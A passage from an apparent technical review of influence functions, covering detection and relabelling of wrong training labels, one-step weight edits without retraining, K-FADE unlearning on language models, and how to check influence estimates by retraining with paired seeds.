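| One weight update or a few queries, where the size of the change matters | ASTRA | A few hundred extra steps per vector reduce EK-FAC's bias. |
| Many queries, all known in advance | EK-FAC with batched queries | One fit and one pass over the training data serve all of them. |
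| Self-influence for the whole training set | EK-FAC | The Neumann series would need a separate run for every example. |
| One query on a very large text corpus | A filter, then either solver | Computing gradients for the whole corpus costs too much, though the filter may miss influential examples. |
| New queries arriving over months, on the same language model | EOGP or LoRIF | After one pass, stored gradients can answer each new batch without another pass over the training data. |
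| A few hundred candidates, when token-level influence matters | Bayesian influence functions | One run gives the influence between all pairs of tokens, but the accuracy on language models needs checking. |
| Checking another method on a few queries | Neumann series, run until it converges | More steps and larger batches reduce its error, while EK-FAC's bias remains. |

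## Finding the examples to remove or relabel

Given a small set of examples with trusted labels, one can rank the training examples by how much each harms the model on that set. Without trusted labels, one can rank them by self-influence, which is each example's influence on its own loss. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes both as common ways to look for wrong labels.

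### Ranking by harm to trusted data

Suppose the owner of the spam filter checks the labels of 500 emails that were not in the training set. The ranking then takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the average loss on the 500 trusted emails.
2. Multiply it by the inverse curvature matrix, using either solver, to get a vector v.
3. Take the dot product of v with the gradient of each training email under its recorded label.
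4. Sort the emails from the most negative score to the most positive. A negative score means that removing the email should lower the trusted loss.

The ranking finds only errors that affect the trusted emails. If none of those emails is an invoice, the ranking may miss a group of mislabelled invoices.

Measuring an output other than the loss sometimes works better. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 colour photographs, a fifth of them with random wrong labels, and ranked these training photographs using 5,000 trusted ones. They compared LiSSA with the plain gradient product and with TracIn, a method from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) that adds up gradient products at several training checkpoints. The table shows the share of wrong labels in the top 10% of each ranking, compared with 20% for random selection.

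| Method | Loss | Output for the correct class | Margin over the next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| LiSSA | 65% | 49% | 78% |

LiSSA beat the gradient product on every output, so the inverse Hessian helped. But changing the output from loss to margin improved LiSSA's result by 13 percentage points, about as much as switching from the gradient product to LiSSA did. This may be because the loss gradient comes mainly from trusted photographs the model misclassifies, while the other two outputs also use photographs it classifies well.

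### Why wrong labels and rare examples have high self-influence

The self-influence of a training example z is

$$\nabla L(z,\theta)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

which is never negative. Divided by n, it estimates how much the loss on z would rise if z were removed. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the label "cat". Without it, the other dogs in the training set make the model more confident that it shows a dog, so the loss on the label "cat" rises. Removing a correctly labelled dog changes little, because the other dogs support the same label. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes an example with high self-influence as "one of its kind", with only itself to lower its loss.

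In logistic regression without damping, self-influence is the product of two factors:

$$e^2 \cdot x^{\top}H^{-1}x$$

Here e is the difference between the predicted probability and the recorded label, and the second factor measures how unusual the input x is. For the earlier email, with a predicted 95% probability of spam, e² is 0.9025 under the label "legitimate" and 0.0025 under the label "spam", so the wrong label makes the self-influence 361 times as large.

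A rare but correctly labelled email can have a higher self-influence than the mislabelled one. Suppose it is the only legitimate email in Finnish, the filter gives it a 50% probability of spam, and its second factor is 20 times that of the mislabelled email. Its self-influence is proportional to 0.25 × 20 = 5, compared with 0.9 for the mislabelled email. Ranking by training loss leaves out the second factor and puts the mislabelled email first, with a loss of 3.0 compared with 0.7.

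The second factor can also help. A model often fits an unusual email closely even if its label is wrong, which lowers the loss and moves the email down a loss ranking. The large second factor partly makes up for this. But if the model has memorised the label and e is only 0.01, e² is 0.0001, and the email will probably be far down both rankings.

### Tests with flipped labels

In the spam experiment with a tenth of the labels flipped, Koh and Liang simulated a reviewer who checked emails in order of self-influence and corrected the wrong labels. They repeated this 40 times with different labels flipped. For the same number of checks, this reviewer found more wrong labels than reviewers who started with the highest training losses or checked at random.

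Zhu and Cangelosi also changed 10% of the training labels at random, retrained the model and ranked the examples by self-influence. They plotted the share of changed labels found after checking between 10% and 50% of the data. They then ranked the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard data set, without changing any labels. They judged 16 of the 20 digits with the highest self-influence to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. For example, two digits labelled 3 looked more like 8s.

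Zhu and Cangelosi do not name the solver for these tests or for their LDS results, so we cannot use the tests to choose between LiSSA and EK-FAC. The top 20 are a tiny part of the 60,000 training examples, and we cannot tell from the count how many errors the ranking missed. An ambiguous digit also may not need a new label. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than ranking by loss, but they report no comparison of the two.

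Results on colour photographs are less consistent. The benchmark in *dattri* (2024) measured AUC, the probability that a random wrong label ranks above a random correct one. Some methods came close to 100% on small models trained on digits. On a ResNet-9 trained on colour photographs, only TRAK, which compresses gradients and can average over several models, did better than the 50% from guessing. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024), a reviewer using influence functions had to check 75% of a set of colour photographs to find 80% of the wrong labels. By contrast, *Integrated Influence* (2025) found similar AUCs for all the methods it tested, on both digits and colour photographs.

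The ranking of methods also changes between data sets, so a good result on one is weak evidence that a method will work on another. On digits with 20% wrong labels, *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions trailed its own method by 3.8% on average and TRAK trailed it by 13.9%.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Self-influence works best when errors are random, because each wrong label then conflicts with the examples around it. If annotators repeatedly make the same mistake, the model can learn it from the other mislabelled examples, so removing one changes little and its self-influence should be lower. Trusted data can still help find these repeated errors.

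Jørgensen and colleagues tested this on 5,842 handwritten 4s and 5,949 handwritten 9s, after relabelling a fifth of the 9s as 4s. They approximated the Hessian of a small convolutional network by its diagonal and averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the network misclassified. At one threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and 0.40% of the correct ones. A reviewer would have to check about 1,110 images, about 96% of them mislabelled. However, a reviewer who doesn't already know which labels are wrong wouldn't know where to set the threshold.

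The result was weaker for chest X-rays, where Jørgensen and colleagues used only the last layer's Hessian. The wrong labels still tended to have higher harm scores, but many correct labels had high scores too. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels.

Jørgensen and colleagues compare the three wrong labels in the list of ten with a flip rate of 20%, but they flipped a fifth of the positive labels and none of the negative ones. If about half of the labels were positive, about 10% of all labels were wrong, and ten random images would include three or more wrong labels about 7% of the time. A single list of ten is therefore weak evidence. They suggest that the last-layer approximation may explain part of the decline, but they did not test a larger part of the network or another solver on the X-rays.

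### Choosing a new label among three classes

When there are more than two classes, a wrong label has several possible replacements. One can calculate the relabelling estimate for each and choose the class predicted to lower the trusted loss most. The vector v is the same for every class, so this needs no further solves.

Suppose a model cannot tell ten blurry training photographs apart and gives them all the same probabilities. Six have the label "cat", three "dog" and one "fox", so training gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ten similar photographs with trusted labels show five cats, four dogs and one fox. For this model, the influence score of a training photograph with label k is

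$$s_k = \frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1$$

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and q_k is its share of the trusted labels. The scores are −0.167 for "cat", 0.333 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". Relabelling a cat changes the trusted loss by an estimated (s_cat − s_k)/10.

| Change to one "cat" | Estimated change in trusted loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | −0.017 | −0.014 |
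| Relabel it "dog" | −0.050 | −0.024 |
| Relabel it "fox" | −0.017 | +0.022 |

The rule chooses "dog", which is also the best choice after retraining. But the estimate for "fox" has the wrong sign, because doubling the number of foxes is too large a change for a first-order estimate. All six cats also have the same score, so someone has to look at the photographs to find out which of them is really a dog.

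In any softmax classifier, the scores of the possible labels, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, add up to zero. If the recorded label has a negative score, at least one other label has a positive score. Switching to the best new label therefore always has a better estimated effect than removing the example, even if the recorded label is correct. The estimate can show which label would help on the trusted data, but not which label is true.

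In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found that they could always reverse a binary classifier's prediction by relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples, provided the classifier had a convex loss. Choosing which labels to change based on one complaint about a blocked email could therefore introduce new errors. Using a broad set of trusted examples reduces this risk.

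### Relabelling compared with discarding

In *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, Kong, Shen and Huang (2022) proposed relabelling harmful examples instead of discarding them. They rank examples by how much each one harms the model's performance on a trusted validation set, relabel those above a threshold and retrain. For two classes, they prove that relabelling lowers the estimated test loss at least as much as discarding, assuming that the examples' combined effect is the sum of their individual effects.

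With three or more classes, their method gives the recorded class a weight of zero and distributes weight over the others so that the loss becomes −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the recorded class. It does not look for the true label. A "cat" in the three-class example would get weights of 0.38 for "dog" and 0.20 for "fox". But if these weights stay fixed, the loss equals −log(1 − p) only at the current parameters, and its gradient there is different from that of −log(1 − p). The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover retraining on fixed weights in this case.

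Kong and colleagues tested thresholds on a logistic regression trained on 11,684 images to distinguish two digits. The table gives the test loss after retraining and, in brackets, the number of images they relabelled.

| Harm threshold | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 0.025 | 0.257 | 1.598 |
| 0.01 | 0.024 (6) | 0.044 (1,439) | 0.101 (6,140) |
| 0.002 | 0.021 (71) | 0.032 (1,721) | 0.047 (6,545) |
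| 0.0002 | 0.090 (530) | 0.039 (1,804) | 0.041 (6,589) |

With trusted data, the method worked even when four out of five labels were wrong. Self-influence would probably fail in that case, because the correct labels would be the unusual ones. But when all the labels were correct, the method at its lowest threshold changed 530 of them and nearly quadrupled the test loss.

The size of the trusted set also mattered. With 40% wrong labels and 100 trusted images, relabelling reduced the loss to 0.07 on the trusted images but only to 0.34 on the test set, because the new labels had overfitted the trusted images. With 1,000 trusted images, the losses were 0.05 and 0.08. One should therefore keep some trusted examples out of the ranking and use them to check the result.

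When deep networks were trained on data with wrong labels, the influence estimates were not accurate enough to filter out all the errors. For these networks, Kong and colleagues also offer a version that selects examples with high training loss, which avoids computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

### Why the state of the model matters more than the solver

In *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested detection and relabelling on CIFAR-10N, a set of colour photographs in ten classes whose labels include real annotators' mistakes. They trained a ResNet-34 for 100 epochs and used 10,000 clean validation images. CIFAR-10N has several versions of the labels, including "Aggregate", which takes a majority vote of three annotators, "Random", which uses one annotator's label, and "Worst", which uses a wrong label wherever any annotator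 gave one.

| Method | AUC: Aggregate | AUC: Random | AUC: Worst | Correct new label: Aggregate | Correct new label: Random | Correct new label: Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 60% | 60% | 66% | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| LiSSA* | 64% | 73% | 79% | 31% | 76% | 71% |
| EK-FAC | 57% | 70% | 72% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| EK-FAC* | 70% | 82% | 80% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
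| Validation minimum | 95% | 96% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| Flat validation minimum | 96% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 86% |

The starred versions use the network from epoch 60, before it had finished fitting the wrong labels. For LiSSA on the "Random" labels, this raised relabelling accuracy from 9%, about chance level, to 76%. On the "Worst" labels, using the earlier checkpoint improved LiSSA's AUC by 13 percentage points, while switching from LiSSA to EK-FAC improved it by 6.

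Ye and colleagues chose epoch 60 because it gave the best detection score. They could calculate that score only because they knew the true labels, so the starred results are optimistic. In practice, one could choose the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, which closely tracked detection performance in their tests.

Their own method trains the finished network for another 1,000 steps on the clean validation images alone, until it is near a minimum of the validation loss. The network then stops fitting many of the wrong labels it had memorised. In the earlier logistic example, if e returned from 0.01 to 0.95, e² would grow by a factor of about 9,000.

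The ordinary harm score fails at this minimum because the gradient of the validation loss is close to zero there. Ye and colleagues use the second-order term instead. If adding a training example with weight ε moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹g, where g is the example's gradient and H is the Hessian of the validation loss, the validation loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\, g^{\top}H^{-1}g$$

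This term is proportional to self-influence, but uses the validation curvature at the new parameters. It estimates how strongly an example conflicts with the validation data, not the effect of removing it from the original training set. On the "Worst" labels, replacing the ordinary score with this term at the new parameters raised the AUC from 42% to 96%.

A "flat" minimum is one where the loss also stays low at nearby parameters. Searching for a flat minimum helped little on CIFAR-10N, but it raised relabelling accuracy from 58% to 71% on a similar dataset with 100 classes. The choice of solver had less effect on detection. Ye and colleagues approximated H by the diagonal of the empirical Fisher matrix, and switching to LiSSA slightly lowered the AUC on the "Worst" labels.

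This method relabels an example with the class that gives the smallest gᵀH⁻¹g. The score has a plus sign in the paper's main text and a minus sign in its appendix, but the rule of choosing the highest score works only with the minus sign. The gradient is usually smallest for the class to which the network already assigns the highest probability. The relabelling accuracy of 85% to 95% may therefore mostly reflect how well the retuned network classifies the training images. Ye and colleagues compared their method only with other influence methods, so it is unclear whether it works better than using the retuned network's loss to find errors and its predictions to relabel them. This simpler approach is worth trying first for anyone with enough clean data to use the influence method.

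### When a person needs to check the labels

A person should check every label flagged by self-influence alone, because the score does not suggest a replacement and rare correct examples can rank high. Using an earlier checkpoint can make these false alarms more common. Jung and colleagues studied correctly labelled images that contradict a misleading pattern, such as a seagull in a desert when most seagulls in the data are by the sea. In fully trained networks, usually fewer than 25% of the images flagged by self-influence were of this kind. The share was much higher early in training, when the network had learned the background but not yet the bird. They fine-tune on these images to correct biased models, so deleting them automatically would remove some of the most useful data.

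With trusted data, the top of the ranking may be reliable enough to correct automatically. In Li and colleagues' test, 96% of the labels in the top 1% of LiSSA's loss-based ranking were wrong, but only 65% of those in the top 10% were. Removing the top 10% would discard about 1,600 correctly labelled photographs along with 2,900 mislabelled ones. Checking about 100 random examples from each part of the ranking can help find a suitable cut-off. Automatic removal does little harm where nearly all the checked labels are wrong. Automatic relabelling needs a separate check of the new labels, because a method can correctly detect a wrong label but replace it with another wrong one.

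## Changing the weights without retraining

Once someone has checked the flagged examples and chosen the corrections, they can use the removal and relabelling formulas to update the model's weights. The update is accurate for a small batch of corrections in a simple model, but its error grows with the share of the training data that changes.

### The procedure

1. Decide for each example whether to remove it or relabel it.
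2. For each removed example, compute the gradient under its recorded label. For each relabelled example, compute the gradient under the old label minus the gradient under the new one. Add these up and divide by n to get a single vector g.
3. Compute δ = (G + λI)⁻¹g with either solver.
4. Save a copy of the weights, then add δ to them.
5. Measure the model's outputs on the corrected examples, on training examples that nobody changed, and on trusted examples that played no part in the ranking. If the loss on the unchanged examples rises noticeably, go back to the saved weights and try a smaller multiple of δ.
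6. If the outputs on the corrected examples have not changed enough, compute new gradients at the new weights and take another step.

Step 6 needs a different gradient from step 2. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ for every example, with squared loss, and its ten training labels are five 1s and five 3s. Training gives θ = 2. Removing the 3s and retraining gives θ = 1, but one update reaches only 1.5. Two more updates using the gradients of the removed 3s would move θ to 0.75 and then to −0.375, because those gradients leave out the loss on the remaining labels. A repeated step must use the gradient of the loss on the corrected data, which gives 1.25, then 1.125, approaching 1.

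Computing this gradient takes a full pass over the data, so the second step can need far more computation than the first. If training stopped early, repeated steps also continue the training.

### How the error grows with the size of the group

For a mean under squared loss, the influence estimate of removing a fraction f of the data is only 1 − f times the true change. The estimate is 99% of the true change when 1% of the data is removed, and half of it when half is removed, as in the example with the 3s. As with a single example, the estimate falls short because it ignores the curvature lost with the removed data.

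A full Newton step uses the curvature of the remaining data, so it is exact when the model estimates a mean. It needs a separate inverse for each group of removed examples, but someone editing a model has only one group. One can draw the batches for the Neumann series from the remaining examples, or fit the EK-FAC curvature to them. If the curvature is an average over the remaining examples, step 2 must divide by the number of remaining examples instead of n.

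When examples are relabelled, the one-step update is exact for a mean however many labels change, but in logistic regression the error grows with the number of changes. Suppose a filter gives every email a 40% probability of spam because 40% of the emails are labelled "spam". Relabelling 10% of all emails from "spam" to "legitimate" lowers that probability to 30% with retraining and 30.5% with one step. Relabelling 30% instead lowers it to 10% with retraining and 16.0% with one step. Two more steps, each with the gradient and curvature recomputed, give 10.9% and then 10.0%.

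Rubinstein and Hopkins prove how the errors scale when k of n training examples are removed at random from a logistic regression with d parameters and random Gaussian inputs. Relative to the size of the change itself, their results imply an error of about (k + d)/n for the influence estimate and √(kd)/n for the Newton step, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10 parameters and 1,000 of 10,000 examples removed, the errors would be about 10% and 1%. The proof doesn't cover groups this large, but they expect random groups of this size to behave similarly.

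The gradients in a group chosen for its influence tend to point the same way, unlike those in a random group. For the worst possible group with k much larger than d, the Newton step's error and its distance from the influence estimate both grow as k²/n², so the proof no longer shows that the Newton step is more accurate.

### What happens with real groups

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested influence estimates for groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. It used logistic regression on five data sets, with 1,700 groups for each. To make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, it grouped examples that shared a feature, formed a cluster or all had a strong influence in the same direction.

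The predicted and actual effects still had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The predictions were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, while the Newton step was close to the actual effect on most of the data sets. Influence estimates are therefore better for ranking groups by their effect than for predicting how much the model will change.

The estimate was reliably too small except when removing a group lowered the test loss, and those are the groups that people most want to correct. A first-order estimate can even predict a loss below zero, as it did in the five-label example.

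A large group effect is also weak evidence that the labels in the group are wrong. In one data set, hand-written rules labelled sentences about chemicals and diseases. A rule's influence on test performance rose with the number of examples it labelled, but not with the accuracy of its labels. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to class balance, because each rule gave only positive or only negative labels.

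They also constructed cases where the ranking fails. If a group consists of c copies of one example, the Newton step for a test prediction equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − ch, where h is the leverage of one copy. Suppose groups A and B each contain ten copies, with leverage 0.02 in A and 0.09 in B, and the influence estimates are 4 for A and 1 for B. The Newton steps are then 4/0.8 = 5 for A and 1/0.1 = 10 for B, so B has the larger effect.

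Rescaled influence functions would not fix this because they correct each copy separately, which would multiply B's estimate by only 1.1. The accuracy proof by Rubinstein and Hopkins assumes that different examples overlap little in their gradients and curvature, which is false for duplicates. A Newton step for the whole group handles duplicates correctly because it removes all their curvature at once.

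### Adding interactions between examples

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, from May 2026, corrects a different error. It keeps the first-order estimate of the parameter change but includes the curvature of the measured output f. With u for H⁻¹ multiplied by the summed gradients of the group, the estimated effect of removal is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}u \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\,u^{\top}H_f\,u$$

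where H_f is the Hessian of f. In the five-label example, the first term is −0.8 and the second is 0.32. Their sum, −0.48, is much closer to the true change of −0.5.

The second term is a sum of contributions, one for each pair of examples. A pair's contribution is positive if both examples shift the model in similar directions, as two similar images with the same wrong label usually would. If removing either one would lower the loss, removing both lowers it by less than the sum of the two estimates.

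The paper compared this estimate with actual retraining on six combinations of data set and model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-9, using groups of similar examples. The estimate had the highest rank correlation with the retraining results in all six, up to 0.67 above that of the plain sum, whose correlation was close to zero in the hardest cases. An older correction, which expands the parameter change to second order, was unstable.

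The loss measured at the edited weights already includes this curvature, so the new term is more useful before the edit, for choosing a group. The paper shows this by selecting training examples for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing those with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3 on seven tasks, below the 63.0 from random selection. Accounting for interactions between examples raised the average to 66.9.

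### How K-FADE edits a language model

Much of the work on weight editing is about unlearning, which means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, do this for language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their method, K-FADE, needs a forget set, which represents the text to suppress, and a retain set, which represents the behaviour to keep. It works as follows:

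1. Divide the forget set into as many equal parts as there will be steps.
2. Fit K-FAC or EK-FAC at the current weights, using only the retain set.
3. Compute the average gradient g of the loss on one part of the forget set.
4. Compute r = (G + λI)⁻¹g.
5. Add αr/√(gᵀr) to the weights, where α is the chosen step size. This moves uphill, so the loss on the forget set rises.
6. Return to step 2 with the next part of the forget set.

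The curvature matrix G limits the damage to other outputs. When the weights change by a small amount δ, the predicted probabilities on the retain set change by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀGδ. Multiplying the gradient of the forget loss by the inverse of G therefore gives the direction that raises that loss most for a given change on the retain set. Including the forget set in G made the updates less selective, because G then also penalised the intended changes.

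Dividing by √(gᵀr) fixes the size of each step, so the predicted KL divergence is at most α²/2 whatever the gradient's size or the damping λ. Without this division, changing λ would also change the size of the step, and λ and α would have to be tuned together.

With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, K-FADE's first step has the same direction as a damped Newton step that removes the forget set. The Newton formula also fixes the step's length, which depends on how many examples are removed, whereas K-FADE's step length is a hyperparameter. Later steps use no gradient from the retain set. As with the removed 3s, nothing pulls the weights back towards the retrained model, so the result depends on stopping at the right point.

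To suppress text over many steps, McKinney and colleagues replace cross-entropy with a margin loss, which compares the recorded token's score with the scores of all other tokens. Unlike the gradient of cross-entropy, the gradient of the margin loss does not almost vanish when the model is confident of the recorded token.

### Why K-FADE uses K-FAC instead of an iterative solve

McKinney and colleagues argue that iterative methods estimate the curvature from small batches, so they would protect the model's behaviour on only part of the retain set. K-FAC combines statistics from the whole set. This argument is incomplete because LiSSA draws a new batch at every step and can cover a lot of data over a long run. Their experiments also don't include an iterative solver.

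A stronger reason is the small damping K-FADE uses, with λ = 10⁻⁸ for one benchmark and 10⁻¹⁴ for another. By the earlier rule of 4.6/(αλ) steps, where α is the step size of the Neumann series, a plain series with α = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁸ could need 460 million steps to converge in the flattest directions. K-FAC inverts its matrix directly, so a small λ doesn't slow it down.

K-FAC also makes λ and α easier to tune. Once the curvature and the forget gradients are available, trying many values takes little extra computation, whereas an iterative method would need another solve for each λ.

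### Results on ToFU

ToFU is a benchmark of questions and answers about fictitious authors. It fine-tunes a model on all of them, then tests how well an unlearning method removes 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, one can also train a reference model without any data on the removed authors.

"Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the edited model's outputs on the removed authors with those of the reference model. A value near 1 means the test found no difference. "Utility" combines nine measures of performance on other questions. The table's last column gives the word overlap (ROUGE) between the model's answers and the correct ones for authors it should have kept. K-FADE took a single step on Llama-2-7b, with K-FAC and the cross-entropy loss.

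| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% | Overlap for kept authors, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent, no curvature | under 0.001 | 0.44 | under 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| SimNPO, a first-order method | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| K-FADE | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

K-FADE's answers about the removed authors came closest to the retrained model's, and it lost little overall utility. But its answers about the authors it should have kept were much worse than the reference model's, with the overlap falling from 0.98 to 0.52. Some of its answers about removed authors were also unlike any the retrained model gave. When asked for one author's genre, the retrained model answered "horror", while K-FADE's model repeated fragments of the author's name.

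The table shows the runs with the highest product of forget quality and utility. Computing forget quality requires a retrained model, so someone using K-FADE to avoid retraining would have to choose the step size without knowing forget quality and might get a worse result.

Fitting EK-FAC on the full retain set took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning, so it saved no time in this test. Using K-FAC, or fitting EK-FAC on fewer examples, was faster and lost little quality. SimNPO took about as long as EK-FAC with 900 examples and slightly longer than K-FAC. In separate timings on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the time to fit EK-FAC grew roughly in proportion to model size. EK-FAC could therefore save much more time when the alternative is to repeat pretraining.

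K-FAC and EK-FAC performed similarly on Phi-1.5, a smaller model. For the same forget quality, both changed the retained outputs far less than a diagonal approximation did.

### Results on WMDP

On the WMDP benchmark, K-FADE suppresses knowledge instead of imitating retraining. WMDP contains multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology and cybersecurity, and sets of related documents to forget. K-FADE took eight steps, four for each topic, using EK-FAC and the margin loss. It changed only the MLP weights in layers 3 to 6 of Zephyr-7B, re-estimated the curvature at every step, and ran on one H100 processor. The table compares it with two other unlearning methods, ELM and RMU.

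| Measure | Original | ELM | RMU | K-FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology questions correct | 64.3% | 29.8% | 30.4% | 30.1% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity questions correct | 44.7% | 27.3% | 27.1% | 27.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.4% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| Fluency (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.2 | 6.86 | 6.71 | 6.91 |
| KL divergence on ordinary instructions | 0 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.029 |

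All three methods brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. On average, K-FADE changed the answers to ordinary instructions least, although its retain set contained none of them. Some individual failures were still severe. When asked how a virus enters a host cell, a standard textbook question, the edited model produced gibberish.

The suppression was also easy to undo. Nearly all of the lost accuracy returned after 200 steps of further training on related biology papers. Adding the saved K-FADE update to the retrained weights restored part of the suppression. Someone who controls the weights can do this, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

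These results don't apply directly to correcting wrong labels, because K-FADE only makes the recorded output less likely, while a relabelling update also lowers the loss on the new label.

### Skipping examples with little influence

Many unlearning methods train for several passes over the forget and retain sets, so smaller sets save time. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking all the training examples by influence, dropping the lowest-ranked ones from both sets, and running any unlearning method on the rest.

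They tested this with the top three methods from a 2023 unlearning competition. Dropping examples from both sets cut the running time by up to about 50%, with little change in accuracy. They also ran membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether an example was in the training data. The attacks did about as well as guessing, with or without the skipped examples. On a set of photographs with 100 classes, they could drop fewer examples before performance fell, because each class had fewer images, so each image mattered more.

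The ranking can take longer than the unlearning. The slowest method that Kleiman and colleagues tried took about seven hours to score 50,000 photographs on one H100. When they removed a whole class, shortening only the forget set saved 20 seconds per run, so recovering those seven hours would take about 1,260 runs. Recording the size of each gradient during the original training takes almost no extra time, but it must be planned in advance.

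Skipping examples saves little computation in the one-solve update, since each example needs only one or two gradients. It can also leave errors uncorrected, because memorised examples with wrong labels and near-duplicates with the same error can have low scores.

### When to retrain instead

Retraining is necessary when someone must prove that the data no longer affects the model. The update by Warnecke and colleagues has a guarantee only for models with a strongly convex loss, such as regularised logistic regression, and only if the original training included carefully chosen noise. K-FADE has no formal guarantee, and McKinney and colleagues exclude cases where people withdraw permission to use their data. Withstanding a membership inference attack is weaker evidence than a proof, because a better attack might succeed.

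Sharding makes provable deletion faster if it is in place before training. It splits the data into separate parts and trains one model on each, so deleting an example requires retraining only one model. This advantage disappears quickly as corrections accumulate. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that 150 changed examples are enough to affect all 20 shards.

Retraining is also better when the corrections cover a large share of the data, or when it takes no longer than fitting the curvature. For a fine-tuned model, one can often return to the weights from before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage on the corrected data.

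Sometimes retraining is impossible because the original data no longer exists or cannot legally be kept. A weight edit may then be the only option, and it can work from the affected examples and previously saved curvature statistics. An edit can also temporarily repair a deployed model until the next scheduled training run.

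## Whether retraining on the corrected data bears the estimate out

An influence estimate is a prediction about the result of retraining, so the direct way to test it is to retrain the model. Because one can test a batch of corrections at once, fifteen runs can be enough: five on the original data, five on the corrected data and five for a control. If the model is too large to train fifteen times, one can test the procedure on a smaller model or on a single fine-tuning stage.

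### How to run the check

1. Before retraining, write down the predicted change in the measured output. Use queries that played no part in choosing the corrections.
2. Train several models on the original data, each with a different seed.
3. Train the same number of models on the corrected data. Reuse the seeds, so that each model has a partner with the same starting parameters and, as far as possible, the same data order.
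4. Repeat step 3 with an equal number of random examples in place of the flagged ones.
5. Subtract within each pair and average the differences over the seeds. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of pairs to get the standard error.
6. Compare the average with the predicted change and with the average for the random examples.

The comparison needs freshly trained models in step 2 because the deployed model comes from only one training run and may be unusually good or bad on the queries.

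When the correction removes examples, the control can be to remove random examples of the same class and similar length. When it relabels them, a fairer control is to have the reviewer check as many random examples as flagged ones and correct any errors, because giving random examples new labels would mostly introduce errors. This tests whether the ranking made better use of the reviewer's time than random selection would.

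Suppose we correct 400 labels in the training data of a neural-network spam filter, and the estimate predicts that its average loss on held-out emails will fall by 0.020. We then train five pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on the original labels and the other on the corrected labels. The loss falls by 0.026, 0.031, 0.018, 0.029 and 0.021. The average fall is 0.025 with a standard error of 0.0024, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.032 that includes the predicted value. An estimate of 0.005 would have had the right sign but been five times too small.

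With several batches of corrections, one can plot the actual changes against the predicted ones. A slope of 1 means the predicted sizes are right on average, and a slope of 2 means the actual changes are twice as large as predicted. A rank correlation such as the LDS would be the same in both cases.

### Why removing one example is a poor test

Samyadeep Basu, Phil Pope and Soheil Feizi compared influence rankings for neural networks with rankings from retraining in *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile* (2020). The correlation was low and depended considerably on the hyperparameters, according to *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), by Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues. Karthikeyan K and Anders Søgaard found the same in 2021.

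The estimates may be right even when the correlation is low. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) argues that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", because variation between runs hides the tiny effect of one example.

The arithmetic shows how bad this can be. Suppose the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one example raises the average loss by 0.001. If one trains once with the example and once without it, using unrelated seeds, the difference has the right sign only 50.6% of the time. To bring the standard error down to half the effect, one needs about

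$$m = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs on each version of the data, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the effect. For the single example, that is 20,000 runs on each version. For a group of 100 similar examples that together raise the loss by 0.1, it is two.

Noise also limits the correlation even a perfect method can reach. If the noise in each measured difference is ten times the typical true effect, exact predictions have a correlation of 0.1 with the measurements. Averaging over 100 seeds raises that to 0.71. This is why LoRIF's leave-one-out test averaged each removal over 50 seeds.

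Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the result of training as a probability distribution over models. Each run draws one model from it, and removing an example changes the distribution. They predict the new distribution by training several models on the original data and adding the influence estimate of the parameter change to each. The shifted models are approximate draws from the distribution of models trained without the example.

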